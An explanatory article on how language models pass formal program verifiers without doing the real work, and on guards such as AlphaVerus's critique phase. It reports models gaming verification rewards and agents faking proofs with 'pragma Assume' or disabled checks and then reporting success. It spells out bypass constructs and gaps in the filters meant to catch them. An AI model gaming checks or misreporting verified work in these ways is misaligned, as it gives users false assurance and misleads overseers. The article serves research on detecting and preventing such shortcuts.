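# Guards against vacuous specifications and proof bypasses in verification by language models

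## What does a program verifier check, and what does it take on trust?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires on every possible input, not just the inputs someone thought to test. A program verifier is software that checks such a proof. Writing specifications and proofs takes skill and time, so for a long time only specialists used the method. In the last few years, researchers have turned to large language models to write them. A language model can generate incorrect code, but a verifier can pick out the programs that meet their specification without anyone reading them.

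The verifier does not check that the specification describes what the user wanted, and it accepts as true whatever the program's author tells it to assume. A language model can therefore pass verification with a specification that requires nothing of the program, or with a proof that assumes its own conclusion. Several groups have built guards against this. For example, *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) adds a critique phase to a system that translates programs from one verified language to another, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) uses a reviewer to screen the output of a code-writing agent.

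### The parts of a verified program

A verified program has three parts. The specification is the formal statement of what the program must do, the implementation is the code that runs, and the proof is the material that shows the code meeting the specification. Aggarwal and colleagues write the verifier as a function of all three:

v(y_S, y_I, y_P) → {0, 1}

y_S is the specification, y_I the implementation and y_P the proof. A result of 1 means the program is correct with respect to y_S. If the result is 0, the verifier also returns error messages that point to the steps it could not prove.

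A method that returns the larger of two integers is enough to show the parts at work. In Dafny, a programming language with specifications built in, it looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a > b { c := a; } else { c := b; }
}
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, a guarantee about the result. Both lines are necessary. A Dafny quick reference hosted at UNSW gives a maximum method for natural numbers with only the first, which requires the result to be at least as large as each input. A method that returned `a + b` would also satisfy that requirement. A specification that accepts some wrong results is called weak.

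A precondition, written in Dafny with the keyword `requires`, states what a method may assume about its inputs. `Max` has none, because any two integers have a maximum. A method that finds the largest element of an array would need one, since an empty array has no largest element. A caller must establish the precondition and may then rely on the postcondition, which the method body must establish assuming the precondition holds. When Dafny verifies a caller, it uses only these clauses, not the method's body. A caller of `Max(3, 5)` can conclude that the answer is 5 because the two postconditions leave no other value.

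The body above is so simple that Dafny needs no help with it. A clumsier body, which counts upwards from a until it reaches b, needs some:

```
  c := a;
  while c < b
    invariant a <= c
    invariant c == a || c <= b
  {
    c := c + 1;
  }
  assert c >= b;
```

The verifier cannot determine in advance how often the loop will run, so the programmer supplies loop invariants, statements that hold on entry to the loop and after every round. Dafny proves that they hold at the start and that a single round preserves them. After the loop, Dafny can use the invariants and the fact that the loop condition is false, which means c is at least b. Together with the second invariant, this leaves only c == a or c == b, which is the second postcondition. The `assert` at the end is an assertion, a claim about one point in the program that the verifier must prove and may then use. Invariants and assertions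 are part of the proof, so deleting them might make verification fail but would not change what the method guarantees to its callers.

Dafny turns all of this into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true if the program is correct. According to the Dafny reference manual, the verifier uses Boogie, an intermediate language for verification tools, and Z3, an automatic SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. Verus, a verifier for Rust, also uses Z3. The solver's search is incomplete, so it can fail to prove an obligation that is true. A rejection may therefore mean that the program has a bug, or only that the proof needs more hints.

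In the proof assistants Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), the author or an automated procedure instead constructs a complete formal proof, and a kernel checks it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes Lean's kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions of Lean's logic and check them. Users therefore trust a small checker rather than a large solver and the translation that produces its input. In both designs, though, the statement to be proved comes from outside the checker.

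### Three spoiled versions that verify

The first way to spoil `Max` is to give it a postcondition that is always true:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a || c < a
{
  c := 0;
}
```

Every integer c is either at least a or less than a, so the solver can prove the postcondition whatever the body does. Writing `ensures true` or leaving out the postcondition has the same effect. Such a specification is vacuous, meaning that a program can satisfy it without doing any of the intended work. A vacuous specification is the extreme case of a weak one, and it can be hard to spot. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that should return the maximum of a list. Its postcondition uses a predicate named `MaxCorrect`, but the predicate only requires the result to be non-negative, so the method verifies even though it returns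 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

The same researchers found good evidence against reading an acceptance rate as a correctness rate. They reproduced an earlier Dafny pipeline with the language model Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause. For those programs, Dafny had established properties such as termination, but nothing about the answer. This is poor evidence that the model was evading the task, because the worked example in the pipeline's prompt had no `ensures` clause either, and the model may simply have followed it.

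The second spoiled version restores both of the original postconditions and adds a precondition that no input can meet:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  requires a < b && b < a
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  c := 0;
}
```

Dafny has to show that the postconditions hold for every input that satisfies the precondition. If no input satisfies the precondition, the method verifies whatever its body does. An exercise in Dafny's getting-started guide leads to this situation. It keeps a full specification of the absolute value of x but replaces the body with `y := x + 1`, and the student has to find a precondition that makes the method verify. When x is zero or more, the method should return x, which never equals x + 1. When x is negative, it should return −x, which equals x + 1 only if x is −1/2. Since x is an integer, the method verifies only with a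 precondition that rules out every input.

If a method has an impossible precondition, verification fails for any code that calls it, because the caller must prove the precondition. A benchmark that judges each method by itself contains no such caller, so the defect stays hidden. Some tools can check for it directly. GNATprove, a verifier for the Ada family of languages, can warn about preconditions that are always false, although AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* notes that the warning is off by default because each check requires an extra call to a prover.

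The third version has the right specification and no precondition. What is missing is the proof:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  c := 0;
  assume false;
}
```

A proof bypass is a language feature that makes the verifier accept something unproved. The most common is the `assume` statement, which tells the verifier to take a stated fact as true. Others are Lean's `sorry` and an axiom that the author adds for a particular proof. Programmers have legitimate uses for these features, such as adding a temporary `assume` to find out which missing fact a proof needs, or to mark a part they haven't written yet. *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a page of the official Verus guide, shows that the verifier accepts the assertion 2 + 2 == 5 after `assume(false)`, and advises that a finished proof should contain no `assume`.

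A model can also bypass a proof with a less crude assumption than `false`, such as the condition it was asked to prove. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reproduces a Verus program in which a language model had to prove that a function correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The loop looks right, but instead of proving it, the model copied the condition from the postcondition into an `assume` after the loop, and Verus marked the function as proved. This kind of bypass can occur whether the code is correct or has a bug, and the verifier reports the same result in both cases.

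### Why a false assumption proves anything

Suppose that at some point in a program the verifier has the assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ and must establish a goal G. The obligation is an implication:

A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → G

In classical logic, an implication is false only when all its assumptions are true and its conclusion is false. If one of the assumptions is `false`, they can never all be true, so the implication holds for every conclusion G, including `2 + 2 == 5`.

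The solver reaches the same result by searching for values that make all the assumptions true and the goal false, and it reports success if none exist. If `false` is among the assumptions, no values qualify. Two contradictory assumptions have the same effect, which is why a < b together with b < a made the second version of `Max` verify. A precondition works as an `assume` at the top of the method body and as an `assert` at each call. The impossible precondition therefore makes the body verify for the same reason `assume false` does. However, callers can notice the precondition because it appears in the method's public contract and they have to prove it, while they never encounter an `assume` inside the body.

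Proof kernels follow the same logic. In a Lean community thread in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Pechersky (2022) derived 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, since the theorem is only that 3 = 4 *if* 1 = 2. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a proof reported none.

A verifier cannot solve this problem by rejecting every implication with a false left side, because ordinary proofs contain many of them. In a linear search, a natural invariant is that none of the elements examined so far is the one sought. Before the first round, the program has examined no elements, so the invariant is true only because there is no element that could make it false. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and the proof of the search loop relies on it.

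### Two gaps

The always-true postcondition and the impossible precondition both fail to express what the user intended. No verifier can check a specification against the user's intent, because that intent is not one of the three arguments of v. Writing the intent down formally only produces another specification, and someone still has to judge whether it matches what the user meant. A tool can catch some faults, such as a precondition that nothing satisfies. But if someone writes `c <= a && c <= b` in `Max` and keeps the second postcondition, the result is a satisfiable, precise and complete specification of the minimum, with no formal error to catch. Breen and colleagues warn that verified code can create misplaced confidence for this reason, and in their own evaluation they treat the specification as trusted.

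`assume false` creates a different problem, in which the specification is correct but the proof does not establish that the code meets it. A machine can check for this because a bypass leaves a trace. The Verus guide page *Assumptions and trusted components* gives a short list of the constructs that introduce assumptions into a program, and the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean reference manual explains that Lean automatically tracks which axioms each proof depends on. Judging an assumption is harder than finding it, because real projects use bypasses to mark where verified code meets code they leave unverified, such as a routine that prints to the screen. The rule can be stricter for self-contained exercises. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests language models on writing code to a given formal specification, screens their output for `assume(false)` and `sorry`.

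### Why sampling selects for both

Human programmers have always been able to write `assume false`, but few would gain anything by deceiving their own verifier. A language model can gain from it when verified code generation is scored by whether the verifier accepts the code. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measured signal without doing the task the signal was meant to represent. Each spoiled version of `Max` would get a full score because the verifier accepts it.

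Many systems sample a large number of candidates and keep those that verify. Even if the model has no intention of cheating, this filter concentrates hollow programs, which verify only because they contain a vacuous specification or an `assume`. Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 samples are honest attempts at a hard problem, and 2% of them, or 19, verify. The other 50 are hollow, and all of them pass because they are easy to verify. Then 50 of the 69 survivors are worthless, even though the model took the shortcut only one time in twenty. The hollow share grows as the model gets worse at real proofs. If only 0.2% of the honest attempts verified, about two would survive alongside the same 50 hollow programs.

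A model's opportunities to pass verification without solving the intended problem depend on which parts it writes. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the code generation task comes with a fixed specification, so the model cannot make it vacuous, but it could still exploit a specification that was already weak. This happened in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where a model in training received full reward on underspecified problems without writing the intended algorithm. A model that writes its own specification can make the specification itself vacuous. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, gives zero reward to `ensures true` and `requires false`, because a vacuous specification that verifies can otherwise score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

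The effects of selection also compound when a system learns from its own accepted output. AlphaVerus uses verified programs as examples in the prompts for its next round, so a trivial program that gets through once can become an example for later ones. Aggarwal and colleagues call this a snowballing effect and added their filter to prevent it.

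## What happens when a model is rewarded only for passing the verifier?

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. When a program computes the score, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program verifier is an appealing source of rewards because it gives a definite answer and needs no human graders. But training on its verdicts can do more harm than filtering with them, because training can teach the model to write more programs that pass through vacuous specifications or proof bypasses, whereas a filter only keeps the ones the model happens to write.

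A model can exploit a weak specification that someone else wrote, write a weak specification of its own, or fake a proof. An experiment can reveal only the shortcuts that its rules allow.

### Training on fixed specifications

Max Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a model that exploited the specifications in its training tasks. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Dafny versions of problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The problems came from the vericoding benchmark, whose builders had automatically translated English descriptions into formal specifications. Each prompt contained the description, the specification, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body to fill in. Tan trained on 618 problems and held back 265 to measure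 progress.

The reward had three levels:

- 1.0 if the program built, verified and passed an anti-cheating check
- 0.1 if it built and passed the anti-cheating check but did not verify
- 0 in all other cases

The anti-cheating check compared the program's `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals. It also rejected explicit bypasses such as `assume false` and `{:verify false}`, an attribute that turns off verification for part of a program. The model therefore had little chance of earning the full reward by rewriting the specification or faking the proof, but it could still exploit any weakness in the original specification.

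The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), had the model write eight programs for each problem and compared them with one another. Program i received an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A positive advantage makes similar output more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight programs earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

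The mean reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 steps, then fell to 0.539 by the end of the run at step 500. Tan gives the first two figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but they are average rewards, not pass rates, because a program that builds without verifying still gets a reward of 0.1. If a share p of the programs verified and all the others built, the mean would be p + 0.1(1 − p), so a mean of 0.581 implies that Dafny accepted at least 53% of the programs.

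### What the model had learned

To find out where the reward came from, Tan looked at the programs the model wrote for five validation problems at successive checkpoints. The verified programs were often very short, with a tiny method body or a call to a function already in the prompt. During training, the model settled on nearly the same text for each problem. Two kinds of defect in the specifications stood out, along with a weakness in the reward.

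Some specifications required almost nothing. In the problem Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model wrote `result := 0;` and received the full reward. This program meets its specification but does not solve the problem described.

Other specifications contained the solution. A problem about the area of a farm came with a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that computed a·b − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the function's value. The model just called the function. Unlike the cowbell program, this one gives the right answer as long as the formula is right, but the model would get little practice at writing verified code.

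This kind of leak is hard to avoid when a problem's answer is a formula, because a complete specification has to state the formula in some form. Dafny lets an author mark a function as `ghost`, which makes it available to specifications and proofs but not to running code. That would stop the model from calling the function directly, but the model could still copy the formula into the method body.

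The weakness in the reward was the partial credit for code that builds. If a task asked for a sorted copy of a list, a program that always returned an empty list would fail verification but still earn 0.1 for building. GRPO can give this small reward a large effect, because dividing by σ removes the scale of the rewards. If one program in a group of eight builds and the other seven earn nothing, it gets the same advantage as if it had verified. Tan observed the model converging on templates that built, even when they did not verify.

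Tan also gives a formula that helps to explain why training finds weak specifications so readily. If the reward is simply pass or fail, and each of K attempts passes independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

The model learns only from groups that mix passing and failing attempts. With eight attempts per group, a hard problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group about 8% of the time. If a weak specification raises the pass rate to 30%, the group is mixed 94% of the time. A model that is poor at real proofs can therefore get much of its early training from the problems that are easiest to exploit.

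Five problems are too few to estimate what share of the 58.1% came from weak or leaky specifications, and Tan presents the inspection as a diagnosis rather than a measurement. The inspection does show that a model can earn the full reward on problems it has not solved, even when a check protects the specification from tampering.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan next cleaned the training data, starting with all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark instead of just the APPS tasks used earlier. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 scored each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, on how faithfully the specification matched the English description, and on how much of the solution the specification leaked. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 1 for difficulty and at least 2 for faithfulness. The filter was also meant to allow only a little leakage, but the exact limit is unclear because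 the thesis gives a condition on faithfulness twice and none on leakage, probably by mistake.

The filter kept 1,149 tasks, 919 for training and 230 for testing. It removed 71% of the APPS tasks and 42% of the tasks from other sources. Both percentages include tasks removed for being too easy as well as those removed for defective specifications.

Tan then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered tasks. Its mean reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of the run. Reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, so the model was not just memorizing them. Tan attributes the lower scores to a stricter and more honest reward. That is plausible, but the new tasks were also harder by design, came from more sources and required a different output format. The drop from 58.1% therefore does not measure how much exploitation the filter removed.

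In a further experiment, the model had up to four attempts at each task. After a failure, the next prompt included the failed program and Dafny's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned 1.0, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75, so success on the fourth earned about 0.42. Changing the specification or bypassing verification now brought a penalty of 0.5 instead of a reward of zero. By the end of training, the model verified 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts.

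### Why the two pairs of figures do not match

The abstract of the thesis presents two improvements, from 2.2% to 58.1% and then, after filtering, from 9.7% to 31.1%. It would be natural to conclude that training on clean tasks starts from a higher base and achieves a smaller gain. The details of the three runs do not support that reading:

| Run | Model size | Tasks | Attempts | What the score measures | Before training | Best | Final |
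|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 7 billion | APPS only | 1 | Mean reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 7 billion | Filtered set | 1 | Mean reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Multi-turn | 30 billion | Filtered set | Up to 4 | Share of tasks verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The 2.2% and 58.1% figures are for the same model before training and at its best checkpoint. The 9.7% and 31.1% figures are for the final checkpoints of two different models. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, verified 5.4% of the tasks before training, so the fair comparison for that run is 5.4% to 31.1%.

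The 9.7% and 31.1% scores also measure different things. The 9.7% score is a mean reward that includes credit for programs that build, so a model whose programs never verified would still score 9.7% if 97% of them built. The 31.1% score counts only tasks that Dafny accepted. Tan warns that the comparison covers two whole systems and cannot isolate the benefit of verifier feedback.

Feedback may have contributed less than one would expect from four attempts. In a log of 320 validation runs from the multi-turn experiment, 90 ended in a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. After a failed attempt, the model often replaced its code with an empty or nearly empty body instead of repairing the proof. Some of the successes may also be vacuous, because the filter depended on a language model's judgment and allowed some leakage. Tan acknowledges that the anti-cheating check cannot fully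 detect an underspecified task.

### Can the reward itself cause the shortcut?

Tan did not train two otherwise identical models on weak and strong versions of the same specifications. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison outside program verification in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each of their tasks describes a set of trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound. The model must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", and write it as a logic program. A simple verifier checks only that the rule labels every train in the task correctly. A model can pass this check by listing the names of the eastbound trains instead of finding a rule.

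The researchers' isomorphic perturbation test detects this by renaming every train and car while keeping their colors and other attributes the same. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer appear in the task. The researchers count an output as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one.

On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano produced 368 shortcuts and the larger GPT-5 produced four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference between models to RLVR, but this comparison alone is weak evidence. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models, which are known to have been trained with RLVR, produced no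 shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, was trained with RLVR for longer and produced 13.

Helff and colleagues' training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier that supplied the reward. With the simple verifier, the model's scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. When the reward came from the renamed tasks, the gap stayed close to zero. In this setting, the simple verifier therefore caused the shortcut, and rewarding the model on renamed tasks prevented it.

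The parallel with Dafny is partial. A Dafny postcondition applies to every permitted input, so a program usually cannot satisfy it by listing the answers to a few examples. In both settings, though, the check omits part of what the user wanted. Helff and colleagues could repair their check mechanically because they knew that the names of the trains should not matter. No comparable renaming would reveal what is missing from the postcondition `result >= 0`.

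A flawed verifier can also make a model worse at the intended task. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models of about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could compute exactly which features of a request determined the decision, so they could train a model on a flawed reward while tracking its true score. One flawed verifier rewarded an explanation for citing enough features to determine the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. Its score from the flawed verifier ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

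Arunkumar and colleagues also found that overly generous verifiers did more damage than overly strict ones, relative to how often they ranked a worse answer above a better one. In all ten replication runs, the model's true score was lower after training with the padding verifier than after exact training, although three of the differences were within noise. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. This gives some reason to worry more about false acceptance than false rejection when training models for program verification, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the likely harm.

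### When the model writes the specification

Tan's filter could remove weak specifications before training began, but filtering in advance is impossible when the model writes the specifications during training. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model receives Dafny code and must add a specification. It earns a verification reward if Dafny can prove that the code meets that specification. The model exploited this reward by writing weak specifications that verified trivially.

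For the `Max` method, the clause `ensures c >= a` is true of the correct code and easy to prove, but it constrains the result much less than the full specification does. Both earn the same reward if they verify, and the full specification is more likely to fail, so the model has an incentive to write the weaker one. *SpecRL* withholds reward from vacuous specifications and adds a test-based reward for more complete ones.

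A model can also write an inadequate specification by mistake. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used commercial coding agents to write and verify security software in SPARK, the subset of Ada that GNATprove can analyze. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote specifications, code and proofs, while a human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results. GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations in total, but for many components the proofs covered only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow and out-of-bounds access.

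One of those components was an implementation of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. An agent swapped two inputs to the function that derives encryption keys. GNATprove discharged every proof obligation because none of them specified the correct order. The opening handshake also seemed to work, since it did not depend on the derived keys. The error appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

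In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, an agent wrote an encoding routine that was correct only for the smallest set of parameters. Again, every run-time obligation passed, but published test values for the larger sets exposed the mistake. Philipp presents neither defect as an attempt to game the verifier. Both defects show that, even without any incentive to cheat, an agent can complete many proofs and leave the most important property unstated.

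### When an agent fakes the proof

In the same project, an agent working on ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, did bypass the verifier. When it could not prove some of the proof obligations, it inserted `pragma Assume`, SPARK's counterpart to Dafny's `assume`, to suppress them and then reported success. The supervisor noticed this during review, and a new rule in the agent's instruction file prohibited it.

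The rule stopped that bypass, but the agent then excluded code from verification in many places by marking it `SPARK_Mode => Off`, so GNATprove did not analyze its body. Philipp did not ban the setting because the project needed it for code that handles network connections, which SPARK could not model. The project relied on written instructions and human review to prevent misuse of the setting.

An engineer writing for AdaCore described similar behavior in an agent that had translated a C++ program into Ada. The engineer then asked the agent to prove the result to SPARK's Silver level, which requires showing that the program has no run-time errors. After much time and computation, the agent had proved very little and had filled the code with `pragma Annotate` statements that justified the failed checks. SPARK provides this pragma so that a programmer can record why an unproved check is acceptable.

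Both accounts show that an agent may fake a proof when simply asked to make verification succeed. Neither involved training an agent on the task, so they cannot show that a verifier's reward caused the behavior. Both describe individual projects and give no rate of faked proofs. Tan's initial experiment cannot provide a rate either, because programs with an explicit bypass such as `assume false` received no reward.

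*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* trains models with an audit that can override the verifier, so a program that Dafny or another tool accepts can still fail. The audit examines the submitted program instead of the model's written reasoning, on the grounds that penalizing hacking in the reasoning can teach a model to hide it.

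## How does the critique phase of AlphaVerus work, and what did it catch and miss?

The audits described in the previous section protect a model during training. AlphaVerus, which translates Dafny programs into Verus, doesn't train a model, but it needs similar protection because it reuses its own output as prompt examples. Its critique phase screens translations after Verus accepts them and before the system reuses them.

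Aggarwal and colleagues released AlphaVerus as a preprint in December 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. They ran the translation experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, an open Meta model that is weak by 2026 standards. A stronger model might find better shortcuts, but it might also be better at detecting them.

### The translation loop

Verus is young, and language models have few verified Verus programs to learn from. More verified programs exist in Dafny, which is over a decade old, so Aggarwal and colleagues started from DafnyBench, a collection of 782 Dafny programs. They excluded the programs that Dafny can verify without proof hints, which left 562.

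In each round, the model receives a Dafny program and some example translations, and writes 256 candidate translations. For the first round, the examples are a file on Verus syntax and five programs from the Verus repository. Verus checks every candidate, and those that verify go to the critique phase. Candidates that have valid syntax but fail verification go to Treefinement, a tree search that tries to repair them. Each node is a complete program, and each branch is an attempt to fix that program using Verus's error messages. Repaired programs that verify also go to the critique phase.

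Translations that pass the critique join a pool of examples for the next round's prompts. The model's weights never change, so any improvement comes from better examples in the prompt. According to the paper's appendix, the system builds each prompt from a random half of the pool. One hollow program would therefore appear in about half of the prompts, and with two in the pool, about three quarters of the prompts would contain at least one.

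The prompts forbid the model to change specifications. The translation prompt includes an instruction to leave the `requires` and `ensures` clauses alone, and the repair prompt repeats the ban several times. Verus cannot enforce this rule because it only receives the translation, not the Dafny original. That job falls to the critique phase, which has three filters: string rules, a comparison model and an exploit model. In the notation of the first section, where v is the verifier and y_S is the specification, a translation y of a Dafny program x survives if

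- the text of y breaks none of the string rules
- fewer than r of 32 comparisons between x and y end in an objection
- v rejects all 32 trivial programs that the exploit model writes for y_S

Only the comparison model uses the Dafny original, so the other two filters can find only specifications or proofs that are suspicious in themselves.

### String rules

The string rules search the program's text for known tricks, including `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions and the attribute `verifier::external`, which makes Verus ignore the code it marks. The search takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same program.

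A search for the text `assume(false)` will not find statements that have the same effect, such as `assume(1 == 2)`. It would also miss the bypass from the first section, in which a model copied the condition it had to prove into an `assume`.

The other two filters probably don't close this gap. The comparison model is prompted to focus on the preconditions and postconditions, which can be faithful even when the proof is faked. The exploit model uses only the specification and writes a new body for it. A translation with a good specification and an unusual `assume` could therefore pass the whole critique phase. A check that parses the program's syntax can reject every `assume`, whatever its argument.

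### The comparison model

The comparison model is a language model that receives the Dafny and Verus programs together and judges whether their preconditions and postconditions are the same. It is prompted to write out each program's conditions, compare them step by step, and then answer yes or no. It is also supposed to consider any functions that the specifications use, because the meaning of a postcondition such as `r == R(n)` depends on how R is defined.

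The prompt allows for differences between the two languages, such as a reworded implication or an added precondition that keeps numbers small enough to avoid overflow.

The system collects 32 judgments on each translation and discards the translation if at least r of them are objections. The appendix lists the 32 samples among its settings but gives no value for r, and the filter's strictness depends heavily on that number. Suppose r were 1 and the model wrongly objected to a good translation 5% of the time. The chance of at least one objection would be

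1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

so the filter would throw away four good translations out of five. If r were 16, good translations would be safe, but a bad one that drew an objection in 40% of the samples would survive about 84% of the time.

Both calculations treat the 32 judgments as independent, which is optimistic. AlphaVerus uses a single language model both to translate the programs and to compare them. If the model misreads a Dafny function when translating, it may well misread the same function when comparing. Taking 32 samples reduces the effect of random errors, but it does little against a misunderstanding that recurs in most of them.

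### The exploit model

The exploit model tests a specification by trying to satisfy it with a trivial solution. It receives the function's signature, preconditions and postconditions, and writes a body. Its prompt describes a trivial solution as one that usually has one to five lines, uses no complex data structures and returns constant values. The model makes 32 attempts. If Verus accepts any of them, the system discards the translation.

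One of the worked examples in the prompt is a function, `compute_power`, that should return 2ⁿ. Its postcondition is:

```
ensures result == result
```

The postcondition `result == result` is true of every value, so a body that returns 0 verifies. The example's precondition also allows n to be as large as 10,000, even though the function returns an unsigned 32-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 2³² − 1. A faithful postcondition would have exposed this mistake, because no body could return 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ in 32 bits.

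An impossible precondition fails this test too, since it lets even a trivial body verify.

The method has an advantage over asking a model for its opinion of a specification, because the model only proposes a program and Verus checks whether that program meets the specification. A successful exploit also makes the flaw in the specification easy to see, as when `compute_power` verifies with a body that returns 0.

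The system stores each successful exploit with its specification and uses these pairs as examples for the exploit model in later rounds. The model may therefore get better at finding exploits over time. Its search is likely to be weakest at the start, when the first translations enter the pool. The published algorithm only adds to the pool and never rechecks earlier translations, so an early mistake would stay there.

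The critique phase can also reject a good translation, because the published algorithm doesn't check whether a verified exploit gives wrong answers. For example, the correct body of the `Max` function from the first section, with its full specification, is a single `if` expression, short enough to fit the prompt's description of a trivial solution. If the exploit model wrote that body, Verus would accept it and the system would discard the translation. The prompt's preference for constants makes such false rejections less likely, but they can still happen with simple functions.

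### What 32 failed attempts show

If the exploit model finds a trivial solution with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it finds at least one in 32 attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)³²

This is 0.81 for p = 5% but only 0.28 for p = 1%, so a specification with an exploit that the model rarely thinks of will usually survive. Finding such an exploit with 95% probability would take about 300 attempts. 32 failures are strong evidence only against values of p above roughly 9%.

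The value of p also depends on how well the model writes Verus, since an attempt can fail because the specification is strong or because the model made a syntax error. Llama 3.1 70B wrote Verus poorly. With a few examples in its prompt and up to 256 attempts at each function, it solved 11.8% of a Verus version of HumanEval. Those functions are much harder to write than one that returns a constant, but the score gives a rough idea of how often the model's code was unusable.

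Sampling many translations makes it more likely that a vacuous one gets through. The system can send several candidate translations of the same Dafny program through the critique phase, and if even one vacuous candidate passes, it adds a bad example to the pool. If ten candidates are vacuous and the exploit model catches each independently with probability 0.81, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88%.

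Some weak specifications have no trivial solution at all, so no number of attempts would expose them. Take a sorting function with these postconditions:

- the result is in ascending order
- every element of the input appears in the result
- every element of the result appears in the input

A function that sorts the list and drops duplicates would satisfy this specification, even though it wrongly turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. But any program that meets the specification still has to put the elements in order, and a one-line program that returns a constant can't do that, so the exploit model would fail every time and the weakness would remain in the specification.

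Whether this matters in practice depends on which kind of defect is more common. *Re:Form*, which trained models to write Dafny specifications, includes a failure analysis of 115 outputs from a trained model with 3 billion parameters. It classifies 60 as weak specifications, 51 as specifications that Dafny could not verify and only four as trivial. Many of the weak ones verified on their own but were too weak when compared with a reference program. These proportions may not carry over to AlphaVerus, because the model had already gone through reinforcement learning and was working on a different task. But they suggest that a search for trivial solutions can leave most of the problem unaddressed.

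### What happened without the critique phase

To measure the effect of the critique phase, Aggarwal and colleagues removed it and ran the loop on 100 programs from DafnyBench. The number of accepted translations rose to a large share of the 100, mainly because the model had started writing `assume(false)`. This first appeared in a single program, which verified, entered the pool and became an example for others. After further rounds, the model was using `assume(false)` in every program.

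The number of correct translations levelled off as this happened. One likely reason is that a program with `assume(false)` doesn't show how to prove anything in Verus. As such programs filled the prompts, the model had fewer useful examples for the remaining translations.

In the previous section's training experiments, rewards changed the model's weights and made shortcuts more likely. Here the weights stayed fixed, but the shortcut still spread because the model copied it from the prompt and the verifier kept accepting it.

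When the researchers prohibited `assume(false)`, the model used other shortcuts instead. It produced trivial specifications and used rarer debugging features, including one that allows infinite loops. Some translations left small gaps in the specification rather than making it trivial.

Allowing infinite loops is a powerful bypass because a function that never returns cannot violate its postcondition. After a loop whose condition is `true`, the verifier may assume that `true` is false, which has the same effect as `assume(false)`. A verifier normally prevents this by requiring a proof that the loop ends.

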